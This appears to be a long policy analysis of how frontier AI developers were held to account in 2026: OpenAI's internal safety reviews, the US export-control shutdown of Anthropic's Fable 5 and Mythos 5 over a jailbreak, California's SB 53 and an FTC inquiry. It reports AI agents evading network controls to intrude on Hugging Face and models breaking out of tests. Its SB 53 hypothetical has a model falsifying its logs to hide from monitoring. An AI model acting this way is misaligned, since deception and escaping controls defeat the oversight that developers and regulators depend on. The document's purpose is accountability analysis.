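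OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, and that also halts the output if the system itself fails. This removes most of the technical delay but does not shorten the time people take to decide, which was the problem on 27 June and may have been again on 20 September.

On 18 November 2026 the company set out the whole process in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model passes through three stages, and a safety review must approve both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next one:

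1. In research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolation from the internet, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm.
2. In internal deployment, employees use the model for real work, where it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code.
3. In external deployment, customers use it, and OpenAI adds further tests, including outside testing for the most capable models.

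The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and the board's committee oversees them. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI will halt training or withhold a release if the evidence of safety does not meet its standard. Any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and the advisory group settles any disagreement.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, also proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in older industries. A safety case would still provide better accountability than a published system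 card because it would be written for particular people who must make a decision, though for now those people work for OpenAI or sit on its boards.

### Judges with a stake in the answer

Internal oversight has a large advantage over most outside control because it can reach a model long before release. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to sell. A regulator that judged only releases would not have reviewed it, but OpenAI's staff could watch it during training and shut it down. They can also see internal logs and unreleased test results that outsiders rarely get, apart from the few assessors the company admits.

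One objection is that the people making these judgments share the company's interests. Many employees own shares, and executives answer for the company's growth as well as its safety. Even the foundation has a financial interest, because its stake gives it more to spend on charity when the company does well. OpenAI's directors can put safety first, as they have promised, and still find it easier to believe evidence that allows a valuable model to go ahead.

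OpenAI's conduct in 2026 counts somewhat against this objection. The company held up its most advanced work twice in two months, and said that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays". In August it estimated that monitoring alone added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it watched. Commercial interest can also favour slowing down, since a company whose models break into other companies' systems may lose customers and attract regulators. But a developer would suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe, and it loses more by pausing when competitors keep going. In September OpenAI called for international standards on when development should slow or stop.

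A conflict of interest does not obviously explain the failures before the Hugging Face intrusion. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone ignored the June alert to protect revenue, and a committee with no stake in the company would not have known about it either. The decision to resume training in October is a harder case for internal oversight. By then the leadership knew about the problem, every further day of delay was costly, and OpenAI itself decided when its new barriers were good enough.

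## The US government's withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic switched both models off for all users that night. Lutnick lifted the controls 18 days later. Herrera and Nolan reported in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that the US government had never before explicitly intervened to limit the release of a frontier model.

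### A voluntary review, one week old

Anthropic's Mythos models are exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. When the company announced the first one in April 2026, it judged the model too dangerous for general release. It gave access to twelve American technology and financial companies so that they could repair their own software before hackers attacked it. Anthropic expanded the group in consultation with the government, which approved a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 others. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked, but officials had begun to distrust Anthropic.

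Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose" without exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration responded by telling federal agencies to stop using the models and labelling the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court.

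On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order calling for a framework under which developers of advanced AI could give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) notes that participation would be voluntary and that the order explicitly barred mandatory licensing. The order divided responsibility for testing among several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, it did not give the central role to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Days later, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models.

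Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations. Fable 5 went to the general public, with filters that screen for dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had together spent thousands of hours trying to break these safeguards before the launch.

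Officials later complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order. Anthropic released the models seven days after Trump signed it, too soon for the full 30-day review under the order, though the company could have waited. It had been working with the government for weeks while officials drafted the order. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had given notice of the release date several times and that the government had not objected. Anthropic said it had received explicit approval.

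### The Amazon report and the Friday deadline

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, also tests its models. That week its researchers found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They referred him to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who had led the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five more companies had called senior officials by the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

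The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An official said the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details.

Lutnick, acting on Trump's direction, telephoned Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to say that export controls were coming. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. and required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, and a breach could bring criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it could comply only by shutting everyone out. According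 to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei rang Lutnick back once he realised this, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

### Recklessness or overreaction

In the officials' account, the export controls were a last resort that Anthropic could have avoided by pausing access when they first asked. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and formerly the White House's lead on AI, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious jailbreak and that Anthropic had then refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. He accused the company of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". A senior official called its conduct reckless (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another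 told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway.

Anthropic denied refusing to resolve the problem. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic said it had seen a report that it believed had prompted the order, and that the flaws the report showed Fable finding were minor and already known. It added that nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow weakness, no developer could release anything.

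Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, though all three are weaker than Fable. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models that Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but outsiders broadly agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. A group of security experts made the same point in an open letter quoted in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

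This evidence answers only part of the government's case. Anthropic compared what the jailbreak had produced with what people could already get elsewhere. Officials considered the model behind the safeguards, which Anthropic itself had called too dangerous to release. If someone had got past the safeguards once, a worse breach might follow. The CyberScoop report *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* attributes this reasoning to the administration, saying the Amazon report had convinced officials that jailbreaks of Fable's more dangerous abilities were close.

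Anthropic had set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, to create a safety margin around the dangerous ones. It says Amazon's jailbreak unlocked only requests within this margin. If so, the jailbreak is weak evidence that an attacker could unlock the dangerous ones. But Anthropic itself decided where the margin ended, and it expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak.

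### A private letter under export law

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter takes effect immediately, and the department doesn't publish it. The department also doesn't have to hold a hearing or invite public comment first, steps it would normally take when making a rule. It has mostly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China.

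The letter relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick said officials feared such services would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain what evidence made this use likely or what Anthropic had to do to have the controls removed.

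Export law probably does not reach this far. When someone abroad uses Fable, the model stays on a server and only the question and answer cross the border. In three advisory opinions issued between 2009 and 2014, the department took the position that using software remotely is not an export (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it. The regulation on military intelligence also concerns only a short list of countries, whereas the order applied to every foreign national.

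The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the government might reply that access amounts to handing over the technology. A foreign laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, a process called distillation. The essay finds this argument unconvincing because engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

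*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework "facially plausible". Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. That would justify blocking such answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign access only if Anthropic's safeguards could not separate them from the rest, which was in dispute.

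No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded its legal powers. It dropped the case after Lutnick lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government can therefore use the same power again without knowing whether it is lawful, and developers can't know whether they must obey.

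### Who had tested the model

Officials say they did not simply take Amazon's word. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once the issue clearly needed attention, but named no agency and gave no results. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reported that when a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that this was a job for other parts of the department and cited CAISI. His answer describes CAISI's normal function but does not establish that CAISI had examined the jailbreak before 12 June.

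According to the Washington Post, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Anthropic released Fable. Amazon had not yet found the jailbreak, so the more likely reason was the growing list of organisations with access to Mythos. The Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos in its own cyberattacks, so the agency probably understood the model's abilities well, but it also had an interest in keeping the model from others.

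Lutnick made the decision at Trump's direction. Kessler confirmed that it had gone through no interagency review and said that none was required. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but a letter imposing a licence requirement does not need their approval. Specialists may have advised Lutnick informally, but the procedure did not require him to consult any.

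CAISI's part after the order is clearer. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and the US official says CAISI and the NSA told them that their first changes were not good enough. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both statements can be true, because even the best safeguards in the industry can be too weak for its most dangerous model. But if CAISI did think highly of the old safeguards, the case for withdrawing the model without warning was weaker. Outsiders know CAISI's opinion only through an unnamed official and the company whose safeguards it was testing.

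### Eighteen days of negotiation

The talks in Washington began on the weekend after the shutdown and had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can yet build. The talks became more technical as Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, went through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often.

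On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and included foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. This version had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it returned first because the government could decide who received it. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to public use the next day. He wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

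The new filter deals with one jailbreak. Fable could still have had others on 30 June, just as it could on 12 June, so the officials must have either accepted a lower standard than the one they reportedly began with or wanted something besides a perfect safeguard. Lutnick's letters point to the second explanation, because they record that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Officials had also complained about the company's attitude from the start. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who said in mid-June that if the models could not be made proof against jailbreaks, the solution might be one where "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

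Anthropic published its own commitments to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials about serious jailbreaks, and supply staff and a large amount of computing power for government testing. This should help CAISI and the other agencies judge models for themselves, but they will partly depend on staff and computing power from a company they are testing.

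The company also proposed a way to measure how serious a jailbreak is, since neither developers nor governments had an agreed standard for when to act. It would score each one on four questions:

1. How far does it take the user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can do?
2. How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
3. How little skill and effort does it take to turn into a real attack?
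4. How easily can someone find out about it?

Amazon's finding would score low on the first question if Anthropic's tests were right. A government using this scale would probably have left Fable online, so officials have a reason to want a say in writing the scale. Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies.

### GPT-5.6 and the planned review framework

On 26 June, the day of the partial approval, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but released them only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. The administration had asked for the restriction, reportedly because of similar worries about hacking. OpenAI called the restriction a "short-term step" and, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default.

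There were grounds to suspect that the June order was a political attack on Anthropic. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. An official said that no other model had then reached the level of Mythos, and that any that did would have to go through the administration. Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to hold back its newest model. This supports the official's explanation, although OpenAI received a request before its launch and Anthropic received a legal order after its own.

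Both companies asked for a settled procedure for everyone. In early July the Financial Times reported that the White House was hurrying to complete one and might publish it within days, with CAISI and the NSA in central roles. S&P Global reported that at the July hearing Kessler still pointed to the June order as the current framework and said he expected the government to develop more rules. Without published criteria, the public could not check whether the government held each developer to the same standard, or whether a model that went on sale had met it.

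### Licensing without a licence law

Critics argue that the government now licenses frontier models in practice, even though Trump's order ruled this out. One person familiar with the June events told Axios that the arrangement was a "de-facto licensing regime" because no company would dare to defy the White House. Kessler came close to confirming this in July. When a congressman doubted that the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The review is therefore voluntary only in name, since a company that declines it risks losing its product.

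The comparison with licensing is too generous in one respect. Under a proper licensing law, applicants know what they must show and who will decide, and they can usually appeal. Anthropic had none of this on 12 June. Amodei had argued only days earlier that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, so the company was not objecting to a government veto as such. He had also asked for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* warns that without broader safety rules, the government may have only private, one-off orders to use.

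The argument for the order is that the government had to act quickly. Fable was already available to hundreds of millions of people, and a working jailbreak could spread among criminals or foreign intelligence services within hours. Congress had passed no law for the purpose, and writing a regulation takes months. If a shutdown turns out to be a mistake, customers and the company lose some weeks of use. The government can reverse a shutdown, as it did here, but not a successful attack on a power grid or a banking system. Mayer Brown adds that using existing powers to act quickly does not prevent the government from writing more precise rules later.

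But the shutdown also took Fable and Mythos away from people who were using them to find flaws before attackers did and repair them. The open letter's signatories thought this made the country less safe. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from the models, and Rozenshtein pointed out that Anthropic might have needed some of them to fix the problem.

Urgency can justify acting on 12 June before a hearing, but it does not explain why the government gave Anthropic no written account of the evidence that day. Within a week of the order, members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for his evidence and criteria. He could have answered them without putting Fable back online any sooner.

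### Judgement first, explanation afterwards

Bovens describes accountability as moving from informing to debating to judging. In June the government judged first, and Anthropic did most of its explaining over the next 18 days. An emergency order can reasonably work this way if someone else reviews it promptly, but here the official who had imposed the controls also decided whether Anthropic had done enough to have them removed.

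The Commerce Department is a regulator, so on paper Anthropic faced administrative accountability. In practice it answered to the president and his cabinet, who are political authorities. This strengthened the government's claim to judge, because Trump, unlike Anthropic's directors, had won an election, but it also meant that the outcome could depend on personal relations. Officials complained as much about the company's manner as about its model, and a regulator with published criteria would have had less room to do so.

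The government had far more power than any outside body OpenAI faced in the Hugging Face affair. It could stop a model within hours, and its order covered even the developer's own foreign employees. It had access to experts at CAISI and the NSA, but no one has shown that they shaped the decision to issue the order, as opposed to the decision to lift it.

The officials also took their main premise from Anthropic, which had warned that a Mythos model without safeguards was too dangerous to release. They did not believe its assurance that Fable's safeguards were good enough. Forums often trust an actor's admissions more than its excuses, with good reason, but a developer that expects this has a motive to say less about the dangers of its next model. Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation in October 2025, yet eight months later he was defending an order that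 made sense only if the company's fears were justified.

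## California's frontier AI law and the federal consumer-protection inquiry

In June 2026 the Commerce Department acted on Anthropic's warnings about its own model but discounted its reassurances. Two other regulators mainly hold developers to their reassurances. California can penalise a developer that breaks its published safety commitments, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against a company that misleads its customers. Developers therefore write much of the standard that these regulators apply to them.

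### Who and what SB 53 covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties and all of the civil penalties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

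The revenue test leaves a gap. A company could raise billions from investors and train a very capable model without ever selling it. It would still have to report serious incidents, but SB 53 sets no penalty for failing to do so. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update these definitions.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following in that incident:

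- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes dangers from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, and from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. Many airliner crashes kill more than fifty people, so the law covers harms far smaller than the extinction that some AI researchers fear. A risk of this size need only be foreseeable and material to qualify, and the law leaves the developer to work out how likely it is.

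### What a developer discloses, and to whom

| What a large developer provides | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Its safety framework | The public | Review at least once a year; publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days |
| A transparency report on each new or substantially modified model | The public | Before or at release |
| A summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally | California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
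| A report of a critical safety incident | Cal OES, in confidence | Within 15 days of discovering it |
| A warning of an incident that puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The police or another suitable authority | Within 24 hours of discovering the danger |

The safety framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including how it decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. SB 53 requires the developer to follow its framework, but does not specify where any threshold should lie, which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable.

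The transparency report summarises the developer's risk assessments under its framework, their results, and how far outsiders were involved. A system card can serve as this report, so the law requires a document that developers already published voluntarily. Developers may remove trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

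Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban does not cover statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

Under California's law, a developer therefore first writes a framework, then tests its model as the framework prescribes and publishes a summary of the results. The state can then check whether the developer kept its promises and whether its statements matched what it knew. The second check is difficult from outside because the developer holds the test results and internal messages.

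SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the attorney general, the federal government or their own superiors about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported critics' complaint that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies for protection. Other employees who report a breach of SB 53 have to rely on an older, general whistleblower law.

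### One incident report, step by step

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves), and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A loss of control over a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

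Suppose an engineer finds that a model in training has falsified its activity logs to hide from the company's monitoring system. Nobody has been hurt, so only the fourth category could apply. The company must decide whether the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the company decides that it doesn't, it files no report, and Cal OES will learn of the event only if someone else reports it.

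If the company decides that the incident qualifies, it has until 16 March to report it through the portal on the page of Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which the public can also use. The report must give the incident's date, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether the company was using the model internally. Cal OES must review the report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. SB 53 does not empower Cal OES to compel answers to further questions, suspend the model or order better safeguards.

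Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. The grounds are a missing or inadequate document, an unreported incident, a misleading statement, or a developer's breach of its own framework. The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. Penalties for several violations could total more.

If the company followed its framework and reported truthfully and on time, SB 53 provides no penalty for the incident itself, though other laws might. In Bovens's terms, the law is strong on informing, but it gives Cal OES little means of debating the account and confines the attorney general's judgement largely to whether the developer kept its word.

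### The first eleven months

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was an early test of SB 53's reporting rules. The state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The intrusion caused no known deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. That left the deception category, under which someone could have argued that the agents deceived OpenAI by evading its network controls and so showed a higher catastrophic risk.

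While the bill was in progress, lawmakers limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually result in harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. This high threshold spares Cal OES many minor reports, but it also excludes many near misses, which are often the most useful warnings. Under a rule that counted only death or injury, NASA would not have had to report any eroded seals before Challenger's last flight.

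Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted his earlier, tougher bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the plans as reviving parts of SB 1047.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the best-known complaint under SB 53. The group accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. Altman had said the model was the first to reach the framework's "high" level of cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework requires special protections at that level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging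 safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have these protections in place.

OpenAI replied that it had to add these safeguards only if the model could also work independently over long periods, which in its view GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release.

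The two sides also disagreed about what the model could do. OpenAI had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks for autonomous work. A court might therefore have to assess the model's capabilities to decide whether OpenAI had broken its promise.

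The attorney general's office told Nolan it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No lawsuit under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026, but that doesn't mean OpenAI was right. The attorney general may have found no breach, still be investigating, or have decided that a penalty of this size was not worth a difficult case. A court case would at least have settled who bears the risk when a developer writes an unclear commitment. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but a safety framework is not a contract.

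The public also has no official count of incident reports. SB 53 exempts the reports and the summaries of internal risk from California's public records law. Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor its first anonymised summary in 2027. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether developers have had few serious incidents or have interpreted the reporting threshold narrowly.

### Trust, and the capacity to verify

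Supporters describe SB 53 as "trust but verify", a phrase from an expert report that preceded the law. The companies know most about their models, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and public bodies then check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, presents this as a way out of an "evidence dilemma". If a government writes detailed rules too early, it may be stuck with bad ones, but if it waits, people may come to harm. Disclosure lets the state gather evidence for later rules.

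So far SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. It requires developers to say how they use outside assessors but does not require them to use any. In November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues listed basic choices California still had to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. They said the state would also need stronger means of evaluating models, fuller information about serious incidents and a way to address *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI takes over the research that produces better AI.

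Few people can do this work. By the time the report came out, one of its writers had moved to Cal OES, another to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. The move to Cal OES gives the regulator expertise it badly needs. The other two show that a state agency has to compete for staff with the companies it oversees, and that experts who assess the rules may later work for a developer.

Two newer Californian laws should add to the state's capacity. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. New York has a disclosure law similar to California's. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) notes that Illinois will go further by requiring developers to hire independent auditors.

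### Deception and unfairness

The FTC relies on a general ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices because it has no law written for frontier AI. The ban covers everything from false advertising to hidden charges, and unfairness and deception have separate legal tests.

A practice is deceptive, under a policy statement the FTC issued in 1983, if it meets three conditions:

1. A company makes a statement, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead consumers.
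2. It would mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. A sincere claim can be deceptive if the company lacked a reasonable basis for it.

Under a definition Congress enacted in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. This test does not depend on a promise, so a company that said nothing about safety could still fail it.

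Suppose a developer advertises that its agents cannot act outside the limits a customer sets, but has records of them repeatedly doing so. The FTC would identify the claim, ask how an ordinary customer would understand it, compare it with the records, and consider whether knowing the truth would have changed what the customer did. SB 53 also holds a developer to its own words, but California compares the developer's framework with what the developer did, not with what customers understood.

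This test is harder to apply to a safety framework than to an advertisement. Few chatbot users have read a safety framework, so a developer could argue that a misleading passage affected nobody's choice. The people a catastrophe would harm may also never have bought anything from the company.

### The subpoenas and the demand for testimony

The FTC began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The inquiry became public on 30 September, when both companies faced scrutiny over security incidents they had not disclosed. On 14 October the FTC sent each company a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena that can precede a lawsuit. According to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy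 policies.

Asking for incident records together with marketing makes sense in a deception case because investigators can compare what the companies knew with what they told customers. The FTC took a similar approach in a 2023 demand to OpenAI. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms* lists requests for OpenAI's advertisements, its statements about the limits and risks of its products, and any research into how consumers understood them. The new demands also cover records of models breaking out of tests, which few consumers would have known about.

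On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. A spokesperson told Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but the agency named none of them. That day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors ahead of one of the largest stock-market flotations in history. It had warned them that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC".

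These demands let the FTC ask its own questions and compel answers, a power Cal OES lacks. An executive who testifies has to respond to follow-up questions, so Bovens's debating stage can take place, though in private. The available consequences are weaker at first, because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban. It obtains an order, often through a settlement, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. But an order can require changes to the product itself. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app, delete facial-recognition models it had built from users' pictures.

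### An agency under the president

For most of its history the FTC had some independence from the White House. Congress created it in 1914 and allowed presidents to dismiss its commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, without claiming any of these grounds. He said her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

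On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the president was entitled to remove a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) commissioner without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the majority read the constitution as giving all executive power to the president. The FTC uses that power when it issues binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, so the majority concluded that the president must be able to remove the people who run it. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent, also about an FTC commissioner, that had protected such officials from removal without cause.

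The FTC is therefore no longer legally independent of the president, who can fire a commissioner for pursuing a company he favours or dropping a case he wants. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that in October ordered AI companies to report and fix incidents immediately. As with the June export controls, the officials in charge answer to the president.

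This does not show that Trump directed the inquiry or that it is unjustified. The FTC subpoenaed both companies on the same day, and almost any consumer agency would have had questions after unreleased models broke into other people's systems that summer. But by late October, Anthropic was the only company the FTC had named when confirming demands for testimony, and the administration had already fought Anthropic twice that year. Curi thought this seemed to confirm a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that it would face disproportionate scrutiny. Under the old rules, a commissioner could have dissented from a politically motivated case without risking dismissal, which would have given outsiders more reason to trust the result.

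California's arrangement is also political, but it divides power between the governor, whose office includes Cal OES, and the attorney general, whom voters elect separately. A governor who wanted to protect or punish a developer therefore could not decide alone whether to sue.

### Promising little and keeping the promise

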